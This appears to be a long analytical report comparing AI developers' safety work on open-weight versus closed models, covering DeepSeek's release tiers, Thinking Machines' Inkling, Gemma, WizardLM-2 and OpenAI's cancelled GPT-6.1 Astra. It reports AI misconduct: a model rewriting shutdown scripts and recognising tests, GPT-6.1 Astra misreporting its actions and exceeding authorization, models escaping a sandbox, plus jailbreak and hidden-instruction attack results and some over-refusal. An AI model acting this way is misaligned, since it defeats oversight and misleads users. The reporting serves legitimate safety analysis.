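Whether Meta spent more on the safety of the open model or of the agent depends heavily on whether lost launch time counts as spending. Suppose 50 specialists, each costing a million dollars a year, worked on the open model's safety for all 71 days. That would cost just under 10 million dollars. Suppose also that the agent would have had 5 million subscribers paying $20 a month. A three-month delay would then have cost 300 million dollars in revenue, before counting any safety work. (All these figures are invented.) The loss would be far smaller if most people used the agent for free, and Zuckerberg has promised free versions for billions of people.

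Muse Spark Open shares its base model with the paid Muse Spark 1.3, so anything Meta did to remove dangerous material before that stage protects both. Meta could also reuse the open version's refusal training in its next closed model. If it does, part of what it spent on the open release will also have benefited its paid models.

The paid models also have continuing costs. Muse Spark powers Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, and Meta has to screen users' requests for as long as the assistant runs on it. The extra training for the open model, by contrast, was a single project. Wang told Axios that Meta had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety and alignment, but he gave no amount and no breakdown between open and closed models.

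## DeepSeek and Thinking Machines: developers whose leading models are open

Meta divides its safety work between models it gives away and stronger ones it keeps for itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American one led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, let anyone download their leading models. Neither has a closed flagship that could take safety money away from the open model, so they are a good test of the idea that developers neglect open models because the money goes to closed ones.

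DeepSeek published strict rules for releasing weights in December 2026, but its flagship at the time, V4 Pro, was probably too weak to trigger the most demanding ones. Thinking Machines tested its Inkling model fairly broadly and concluded that publishing it would add little risk. Both companies decide how much care a model needs largely by comparing it with what people can already download. That makes sense for one release but works less well when every developer does it.

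### How the two companies earn money

DeepSeek sells hosted access to its models. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about $70.7 million. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* reported a gross margin of 82.9 percent on its programming interface, which means about $17 of every $100 that customers paid went on the direct costs of serving them. By September, after a price rise, DeepSeek's revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

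At that rate, a safety team of 50 people costing $200,000 each (invented figures) would take 1 percent of revenue. DeepSeek also raised nearly $16 billion from investors in a single funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. In an earlier round, most investors received no voting rights and agreed to leave their money in for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told them he put basic research ahead of short-term profit and would keep building open models. So DeepSeek can afford a lot of safety work on a free model.

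DeepSeek has less reason than OpenAI to spend on filters for its own service. Other companies can host V4 Pro too, so a customer who finds DeepSeek's filters annoying can switch to a host that has none. That host also saves the cost of running filters.

Thinking Machines earns money from Tinker, a service on which customers fine-tune models with their own data. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* reports that Tinker charges per million tokens of training, supports other companies' open models and lets customers download the results. On July 15, 2026, the company released Inkling, another model those customers can fine-tune. Willison notes that Inkling is meant to be a good base for fine-tuning and that, by the company's own admission, it is not a frontier model.

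Selling fine-tuning complicates safety work, because attackers use the same technique to remove safeguards. Thinking Machines might hesitate to build a model that resists retraining if that also made the model harder for ordinary customers to fine-tune.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek requires separate approvals for its hosted service and its published weights. A model that passes for hosted use does not automatically qualify for open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

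The first step is testing in all four areas. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek asks, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it must test the model again with the service's guardrails switched off. This reflects how people could run a downloaded copy, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

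DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. It assigns a separate tier for each risk area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still be subject to the strictest rules if it is unusually good at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Requirements for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard assessment, including tests without guardrails |
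| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, committee approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a level it would not accept. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that at L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that still work after release. That favours work on the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, over filters. At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless the analysis shows a safety margin and the company records it internally.

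A new ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 or above. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Some members will presumably want the model released, but DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release.

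DeepSeek says it will not go ahead if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. Its options then include pausing the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek has much less to do once it releases a model's weights. It promises to monitor public reports and research about its models and to accept reports of problems. It also lists its licence and terms of use as safeguards. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which places no limits on what people do with a model.

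### One model through both channels

Suppose DeepSeek has built a new model that can complete 60 of 100 test attacks on software. The strongest open model completes 54 and the leading closed models complete 80. In the other three risk areas, the new model is weaker than the strongest open one. It is therefore L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. (The scores are invented, and DeepSeek would use many tests rather than one.)

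For the hosted service, DeepSeek tests the model with its guardrails on. Suppose the guardrails block nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so that only 6 of the 100 get through. DeepSeek might reasonably accept that and start selling access, since it can also watch for abuse and improve the filters later.

For the weights, the relevant figure is 60 attacks. DeepSeek has to analyse how close this is to its red line, add safeguards that will still work after release, consider widening access in stages and persuade the committee. It might also train a new version on less hacking material. If that version completed only 50 attacks, it would fall below the strongest open model and presumably drop to L1, where DeepSeek could publish it after the standard assessment.

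Suppose the original model had completed 82 attacks. DeepSeek could still sell hosted access if the guardrails worked well enough. But to publish the weights, it would need to document a margin between the risk and its red line, and the policy sets no number for either. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not promised to publish its full margin analyses, so outsiders could find it hard to judge how cautious an approval was.

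DeepSeek's model cards may help a little. According to 程, each one will confirm that the company carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain why it decided to release the model.

The policy is too new for anyone to know whether DeepSeek will keep to it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, cautions that companies may not enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek could have commercial reasons either to release an L3 model's weights or to withhold them. If it withheld them, it would lose some users and some of its reputation for openness, but it would also be the only seller of its best model, at a high profit margin. Withholding the weights would therefore not prove that safety was the reason.

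### V4 Pro with and without guardrails

A week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) showed why the company needs two sets of tests. The August version of V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

That result needs caution because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests. The guardrails also raised safety scores by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, when people tried to get round the safeguards.

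DeepSeek paid for Concordia's evaluation but settled the fee in advance and agreed not to review or change the findings. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that the August version was much safer than the one DeepSeek had released in April. This suggests that DeepSeek was doing safety work on its open flagship before it published any rules. The evaluation is weaker evidence of pre-release work, since Concordia published it more than three months after the date of the version it tested. Concordia also worked only through the programming interface, so it could not retrain the weights as an attacker might.

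Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested. The model would therefore probably count as L1 throughout under the new policy. The US government's evaluators had also found the April version about eight months behind the US frontier in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

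So DeepSeek could have released V4 Pro under its new rules without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. It would still have had to test the model without guardrails, but that is probably the cheapest of the extra steps, since the company can run much the same questions with and without them. The policy could require far more work on a stronger successor, but for a model like V4 Pro it adds fairly little to what DeepSeek would do for a hosted service.

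### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) two weeks after releasing Inkling. The paper describes three kinds of safety testing, which covered both Inkling and a lighter model, Inkling-Small.

The company first ran its own tests. Some measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Others checked how the models responded to harmful requests, including when they had access to tools. Because Inkling accepts pictures and sound as well as text, the company created harmful prompts in all three forms and in 17 languages, and paired them with similar-looking harmless ones. The results were in line with those of other open models.

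Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break its developer's rules. Handshake AI covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to get dangerous information about weapons and hacking from the model. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

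Thinking Machines ran a worst-case fine-tuning study, following the approach that Wallace and colleagues had developed for gpt-oss. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company made versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do without safeguards. The card gives no scores for these versions, but this is still more than most developers of open models had reported when Casper and colleagues checked. The study probably cost Thinking Machines less than it would cost most companies, because Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service.

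The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. General scores in the model card make this plausible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Inkling scored 63.8 percent, while GLM-5.2, an open model released a month earlier, scored 82.7 percent. Coding is not the same as hacking, but a criminal who wanted a free model to write software would have had little reason to choose Inkling over GLM-5.2.

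Inkling resisted dangerous requests well for an open model. It scored 78.0 percent on the adversarial part of the FORTRESS test, compared with 36.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 82.4 for OpenAI's paid GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0 but did much worse than the others on the test's harmless requests.

Thinking Machines admitted that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests when users framed them as role-play or asked indirectly. It said the same was true of any open model and advised businesses to add their own filters. That advice puts some of the cost of safety on the people who build products with Inkling.

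The delay seems to have been short. On the day Inkling came out, Thinking Machines offered a preview of Inkling-Small and said it would release the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Both models' weights were public by July 31, at most 16 days later. If the remaining tests included safety tests, they did not delay the release much.

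### Why a weaker model can need less work

The argument from marginal risk is that attackers will use the best tool available, so releasing a worse one changes nothing. If criminals make 1,000 attempts at some crime each year and the best free model lets 200 of them succeed, a new free model that would let only 150 succeed adds no successes, because the criminals will keep using the old one. Even if the new model's developer spent 5 million dollars on perfect safeguards, they would prevent no crimes.

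If the new model would let 210 succeed, it adds 10, and perfect safeguards could prevent at most those 10. In general, safeguards against deliberate misuse can't prevent more harm than the release would add. A developer well behind the frontier can therefore spend modestly on them in good conscience. It mainly has to pay for a reliable comparison of models, and running the same tests on a few models costs much less than building protections that survive tampering.

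The argument is weaker for accidental harm. A teenager in distress who talks to an app built on Inkling has not compared models and will not switch to a more dangerous one if Inkling responds safely. Improving Inkling's answers helps that teenager even if worse models exist. So Thinking Machines had good reason to have Handshake AI test such conversations, even though Inkling was behind the frontier.

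Thinking Machines Lab says in its account of the tests that it is important, but not sufficient, for a model not to advance the frontier of dangerous abilities. The company also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. A model can score below the best models on every test and still attract new attackers because it runs on cheaper hardware. This is a reason to look separately at smaller versions such as Inkling-Small, since the full Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even when compressed, far more than a home computer has.

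A developer's self-interested reasons to be careful also don't shrink as fast as the risk its model adds. If someone commits a crime with Inkling, the press will name Inkling, even if the same person could have used GLM-5.2 instead.

Some developers apply the same logic to protecting weights from theft. One policy on METR's website, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), requires robust protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open model. Stealing a weaker model would give a thief nothing beyond what is already freely available.

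### How small additions accumulate

The usual reply is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new best open model raises the number of successful crimes, 200 in the earlier example, by 5 percent. The first model adds 10, which its developer might fairly call immaterial, and the tenth adds about 16, which still looks small next to the total. After ten releases the number has risen from 200 to about 326, even though no model looked much worse than the one before it.

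DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with the strongest open one, so each stronger open release raises the baseline. A model that beats the baseline is L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If a less careful company then publishes something stronger, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, although it hasn't changed. DeepSeek could then release it with the standard assessment, even if the committee had rejected it a month before.

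That is defensible for a single decision, because anyone who wants to do the harm already can. But the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for the rest. The tiers also put most of the expensive work on whoever leads. A company that waits for a rival to publish first can skip the analysis and the vote, and so do less safety work on an equally capable model.

An absolute limit would prevent this, since a model over the limit would stay over it whatever other companies did. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as that limit, but its policy requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. DeepSeek does tell evaluators to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk, according to 程. This at least makes them consider the whole series of releases, though DeepSeek has not published a figure for the cumulative contribution at which it would stop a release.

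Still, one developer can't do much about accumulation by itself. If DeepSeek held back a model that would add 10 successful crimes, and another company published a similar one a month later, DeepSeek would have prevented about one month's share of those crimes. The accumulation argument therefore supports limits that all developers share more strongly than it supports any one developer spending much more on a model that is already behind.

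Thinking Machines will face this problem soon if its models improve, and Axios reported in July that it was already training stronger successors. The company says it plans to publish more detailed rules, including conditions for stopping a release. It also favours widening access in stages, from an ordinary API to hosted fine-tuning and then to open weights. That would keep customers on Tinker for longer, so a pause there would be as hard for outsiders to interpret as Z.ai's two-week pause was.

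In the meantime, Thinking Machines Lab is funding outside work on some of the unanswered questions. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open models. Dollar figures for safety spending on open weights are rare. However, credits cost the company less than their face value, and the announcement does not include the number of grants. One suggested topic is how to estimate a model's marginal risk and the most harm it could do after release. Thinking Machines had relied on estimates of both when it published Inkling.

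## Gemma and WizardLM-2: open releases that got lighter checks

Thinking Machines tested Inkling fairly broadly even though other open models were stronger. Google, a far richer company, reported fewer dangerous-capability tests for Gemma 3, a free model from March 2025, than for its paid Gemini models of the same period. Google said it did less testing because it had already tested stronger models. A year earlier, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 without a safety test that the company required.

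These two cases are the best evidence that an open release can get less safety work than a paid one. Open models have also behaved less safely on average in some studies, but the models compared differ in so many other ways that the results are weak evidence of how much developers spent on safety.

### A shorter list of tests for Gemma 3

Gemma is Google's family of small open-weight models. People had downloaded them more than a billion times by August 2026, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). One user can download a model many times, so there are fewer users than downloads, but any flaw Google missed would still be on a great many computers.

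In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google accepts that the "irreversible nature of weight releases requires rigorous risk assessment". In the same paragraph, it says it chose "a streamlined set of evaluations" for Gemma 3. Its rule of thumb was that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about less capable ones, and it would reserve in-depth tests of dangerous abilities for models that might pose a heightened risk.

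Google reported two kinds of safety test for Gemma 3. In the first, people judged whether the model's answers to a large number of computer-generated hostile questions broke Google's content policies. Because Gemma 3 was better at science than earlier versions, Google also tested it with multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical dangers. It concluded that the model had little knowledge of these dangers.

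Google had put its previous open model through more tests. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports results on similar multiple-choice questions and also on hacking puzzles, where Gemma 2 did much worse than the paid Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google went further with its next flagship, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests against "critical capability levels", Google's term for the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Experts judged Gemini's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and outside organisations ran their own tests.

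| Model | Reported tests of weapons knowledge | Reported tests of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (open, 2024) | Multiple-choice questions | Hacking puzzles |
| Gemma 3 (open, March 2025) | Multiple-choice questions | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (paid, 2025) | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions, plus outside testers | Yes; reached an early-warning level |
| Gemma 4 (open, 2026) | None | None |

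Google's rule of thumb is reasonable, but only while the stronger model is safe. If a strong model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker model trained by the same company on similar data probably can't either. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for hacking, which Google took as a sign that its models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future. Such a result gives no assurance about a weaker model unless the gap between the two is known to be large. As flagships become more dangerous, Google will be able to clear fewer open models this way.

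The gap was probably large for Gemma 3. Google later reported a rating of 110 for the largest Gemma 3 model on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, compared with 2150 for the largest Gemma 4. A model that weak at programming is unlikely to be good at hacking. Google also made the marginal-risk argument, saying that Gemma 3 would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available.

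Fine-tuning is a harder problem for the rule. An attacker can retrain Gemma but can't freely retrain Gemini, so a test of Gemini as customers receive it may not show what a modified Gemma could do. OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss for this reason, but Google reported none for Gemma 3.

It isn't clear how much money Google saved by testing less. Building good tests is expensive. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put more than 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 of paid model access into the security tests for AI agents described in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour alone would come to $1.6 million. But running an existing test on one more model costs much less, and Google already had hacking tests from Gemma 2. It probably saved mostly staff time and days on the schedule, which fits its remark that it was balancing "development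 speed with targeted safety testing".

### Gemma 4 and the claim of equal standards

Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026). Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, states that the model goes through "the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". If so, Google now tests its free models as much as its paid ones before release.

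The published results are too limited to confirm this. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers harmful content, such as hate speech, harassment, sexual material and encouragement of suicide. Google writes that Gemma 4 produced "minimal policy violations" and did much better than Gemma 3 in every category, but it gives no rates. It ran these tests without safety filters, which is appropriate for an open model. Google reports no results on hacking or weapons, not even from the multiple-choice questions it used for Gemma 3.

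Google may have run the full set of Gemini tests and published only some of the results. Or it may have meant that Gemma and Gemini go through the same content tests, while it still relies on Gemini's results for the more dangerous abilities. The second reading is a little more likely because the report repeats the line about balancing speed with targeted testing.

The missing results matter more for Gemma 4 because it is much more capable than Gemma 3. Its largest version scored 84.3 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from 42.4 percent for Gemma 3, and 80.0 percent on a coding test, up from 29.1 percent. Google has reported fewer dangerous-capability tests with each generation of Gemma since 2024, while the models have become far better at the skills those capabilities depend on.

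Google could again defend itself by pointing to stronger open models, but it would need to compare Gemma 4 with models of similar size. In June 2026 several open models, including versions of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, ranked above Gemma 4 in a public contest where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. One of them, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and needs specialised hardware. The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion and takes up about 19 gigabytes when compressed, so it can run on a good home computer.

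Outside tests suggest that Gemma's refusals got worse and then improved. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for many different prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers. These attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7 percent against Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent against Gemma 4. The researchers repeated the experiment only three times, too few to establish statistical significance, though the models ranked in the same order each time. Gemma 4 still did badly on misinformation, where 52.8 percent of the attacks worked.

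Google's lighter testing of Gemma 3 does not by itself explain the model's poor result, because the tests it cut were for dangerous abilities, and cutting those would not make a model refuse less. The researchers suspect that adding image understanding disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 did best of the three, even though Google reported the fewest dangerous-capability tests for it. How well a model refuses is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly its developer tested it for dangerous abilities.

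### The missed test on WizardLM-2

WizardLM-2 is a simpler case, because its researchers released it without the toxicity testing that Microsoft required. In mid-April 2024, a team at Microsoft's research group in Beijing published the model's weights, and the company took them down within hours. In an April 16 apology, which Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process and had "accidentally missed" the test. It said it was completing the test quickly.

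Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which excerpts a report by The Information. The board tested models for harmful behavior, such as producing violent or disturbing content. On paper, the approval requirement was the same for free and paid models.

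Microsoft withdrew the model too late to stop it from spreading. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment. One of those copies, posted by the user alpindale as *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still available in July 2026 and had 9,808 downloads over the previous month. Companies also sold access to the model for more than two and a half years. The last provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, stopped serving it on November 18, 2026, according to the site's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page.

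OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest in the model after the takedown, from Reddit users who assumed it must be toxic. OctoAI, which was hosting the model, had another company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft's team had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.3 out of 100, against 89.5 for Mixtral 8x22B, the Mistral model it was built on.

OctoAI also reported that WizardLM-2 beat an older Mixtral model trained to follow instructions, and gave the older model a score of 92.9. That figure looks like a mistake, because OctoAI's category scores for that model average 98.5. WizardLM-2 was probably about as inoffensive as its competitors. However, OctoAI wanted customers for the model, so it had a reason to publish a reassuring result. A toxicity test also doesn't cover help with weapons or hacking. Still, the missed test probably did little harm in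 this case, because Mistral had already published the base model, which scored worse.

The Microsoft team may have missed the test partly because an open release takes so little work. A few researchers can upload files to a public website in an afternoon. To sell a hosted model, a company usually also needs servers, billing, contracts and customer support, and someone working on these may well ask whether the safety board has approved the model. A safety check is therefore easier to miss for a free model, even if the company intends to treat both equally. This is only a plausible explanation, and we can't tell from one accident how often such checks get missed. A company could easily fix the problem by blocking researchers from uploading weights until the board has approved the release.

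Microsoft seems to have acted to protect its reputation, but only after the release. It withdrew a free model within hours, before anyone had reported that the model had done harm, and accepted the embarrassment of a public apology. This supports the idea that a company protects its name even when a model earns nothing, but the fear of embarrassment did not get the test done beforehand, when it would have helped. The people who release a model may also be less affected by damage to the company's reputation than the company is. *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the team's leader announced about a year later that he and the team had moved to the Chinese company Tencent.

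### How open and paid models behave in the same tests

On average, open models do worse when outsiders test their safety, as one might expect if developers routinely spent less on it. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medicine. A model could refuse or send the robot a plan of action. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

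The median violation rate was 23.7 percent for the 26 paid models and 72.8 percent for the 46 open-weight ones. Nakao and Takemoto also gave each model 270 harmless versions of the instructions. Across all 72 models, they found no significant link between refusing harmless instructions and refusing harmful ones, so the paid models did not achieve their lower rate just by refusing everything.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI agents that use email, payment services and similar tools. Their platform imitates more than 50 such services and checks whether an attack changed something, such as moving money out of an account. Some attacks came from the user, and others from a third party who hid instructions in material the agent would read.

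When the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded most often against an agent running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 59.6 percent. Chen and colleagues concluded that closed models resisted this kind of misuse much better. But agents built with Google's development kit were the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, at 55.7 percent, and the researchers found that agents using Gemini resisted openly malicious requests better than hidden ones. Paid models are therefore not safer against every kind of attack, and safety depends on the program around the model as well as the model itself.

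### Why the gap does not measure spending

Much of the 49-percentage-point gap in the robot study may come from differences between the models compared, rather than from neglect. The open models ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and many were small enough to run on a laptop. Nakao and Takemoto estimated the effects of size and release date together, and found that larger and newer open models were safer. A model one standard deviation larger than average, on a logarithmic scale, had a violation rate about 10.5 points lower, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate about 13 points lower.

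As a rough illustration, if the same relationship held for paid models, one that was two standard deviations larger and newer than a typical open model would have a violation rate about 47 points lower, almost the whole gap. Companies rarely publish the size of their paid models, so Nakao and Takemoto could not include them when estimating the relationship. Age can't explain the whole gap, because paid models had lower violation rates than open models released at about the same time.

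The open group also includes 14 medical versions of other open models. Outside organisations made most of these, so their scores reflect those organisations' choices as well as the original developers'. Removing them might not change the results much, since on average they scored about as well as the models they were based on. The researchers ran the open models on their own machines but reached the paid ones through the developers' services, where filters may have stopped some requests. Such filters count as safety spending, but they don't show whether a developer put less work into the open model itself.

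The open and paid models also came from mostly different developers. Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek made the open models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made the paid ones. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest average violation rate, 13.5 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for Llama. But Anthropic had no open model in the study, so this difference can't show whether one company treats its open and paid models differently. The study also did not test OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had gone through far more pre-release work than most open models.

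Comparing Gemma with Gemini controls for more than any other comparison of open and paid models here. Google makes both and is the only company with models in both groups. The instructions and the judge were the same, and the models came from roughly the same period. Gemma's average violation rate was 64.4 percent, and Gemini's was 28.0 percent.

Even that gap has other explanations. Gemma's results varied widely, and one of the worst came from a version with only a billion parameters, far smaller than any flagship is likely to be. A small model may follow harmful instructions because it doesn't understand what they would do to a patient, however much its developer spent on safety training. Nakao and Takemoto also switched off extended reasoning for the other models but couldn't for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that reasoning may have helped it recognise harmful instructions. It refused 34.4 percent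 of the harmless instructions too, so part of its good score came from excessive caution.

Comparing gpt-oss-120b with a paid OpenAI model such as GPT-5.2 in the same agent program would also hold the developer constant, but it would still mix the effects of size, age and filters. To separate these effects, researchers could send the same harmful requests to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, and to the same model on its developer's service. Any difference would come mostly from the service's filters and other protections. They could then test the downloaded copy against a paid model of similar ability, also without filters, to compare the effects of their safety training. Only the paid model's developer could arrange that second test, because nobody else can switch off its filters.

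## Closed flagships held back for safety: GPT-6.1 Astra and others

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, delayed or cancelled several paid models for safety reasons, and the US government was behind two more interruptions. Developers can switch off a paid model at any time, so the inability to recall published weights can't be their only reason for caution. The danger a model poses seems to explain most of these delays better than whether people can download it.

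### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers. On September 28, news came that it had dropped the launch. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) describes the model as better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

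Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. It was more deceptive, as it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did badly at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

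Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose someone asks the model to free up space on a shared drive, and it deletes a folder of old contracts without permission, then reports that it removed only duplicates. The user has no reason to check the backups until somebody needs a contract.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers want from an agent, so the fault was closely tied to the improvement.

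Beaumont calls this a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model. "Cancellation" is probably more accurate, because Zeff writes that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o after launching it in 2025, and it could have done the same with this model if things went badly, but withdrawing an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI had learned this in July, when models it was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

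The case for immediately launching a hosted model assumes that a flaw would do little damage before the developer switched the model off. In the earlier invented example, launching a quarter early was worth 5 million dollars. If there were a 10 percent chance of the model doing 60 million dollars of damage in that quarter, the expected damage would be 6 million dollars and the developer should wait. So the risk of permanent damage can be as strong a reason to delay a launch as being unable to withdraw the model.

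OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, because its own customers would have suffered from both faults.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI has not given a figure for the lost revenue, and it still had other products to sell. On September 29, the day after the news, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at coding, using a computer and professional work for a fifth of the price: $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50. Schenck (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that customers in ChatGPT Work and Codex got it first. OpenAI also reopened its $200-a-month plan and added a $500 one, according to 衡宇 (2026) in *OpenAI光速上新GPT-6.1 Sol！一晚上25项更新，都在这里了*.

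The loss therefore depends on what customers did instead. OpenAI lost nothing on those who stayed with GPT-6 Astra, but received less revenue from those who settled for Sol, which is much cheaper to use. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 GPT-6.1 Sol，性能媲美 Astra、费用仅为 1/5*, gives an average cost per task of $5.47 for Sol and $23.80 for GPT-6 Astra on a set of scientific problems. If GPT-6.1 Astra had cost the same as its predecessor, each such task that moved to Sol would have brought OpenAI about $18 less, though it would also have used less computing power.

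Some customers may have gone to a competitor. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, a software developer's blog post, predicted that the news would disappoint people whom Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had already attracted with its price and quality. If 50,000 customers paying $200 a month had left for three months, OpenAI would have lost $30 million. (Both numbers are invented, and the real loss could be far larger or close to nothing.)

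Reece also presumed that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper story to lower expectations before its annual conference the next day. Beaumont points out that AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that day. The conference and the meeting were good reasons to publicise a cancellation, but weaker reasons to cancel. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have announced a short delay, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and still sold the model.

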